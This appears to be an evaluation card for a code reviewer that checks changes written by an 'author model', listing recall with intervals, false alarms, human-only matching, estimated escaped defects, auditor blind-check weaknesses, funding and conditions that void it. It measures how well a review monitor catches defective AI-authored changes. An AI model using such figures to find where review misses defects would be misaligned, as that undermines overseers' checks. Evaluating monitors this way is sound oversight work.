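| Recall, with its unit and range | 83% of defective changes (95% range 70% to 93%) |
| Recall by severity and type | 80% for serious defects (42% to 99%), based on one miss in the audit |
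| False alarms | 100 sound changes wrongly flagged |
| Matching | Two engineers decided whether each finding identified the defect; no AI judge |
| Stage | First review, before the author made any repairs |
| Estimated escapes | 180 defective changes (66 to 387), before later checks |
| Known weaknesses | Auditors found only 30 of 50 known defects in a blind check, so true recall is probably lower |
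| Independence | The company that sells the reviewer paid for the test but didn't choose the sample |
| Expiry | Void if the author model, reviewer or mix of changes shifts |
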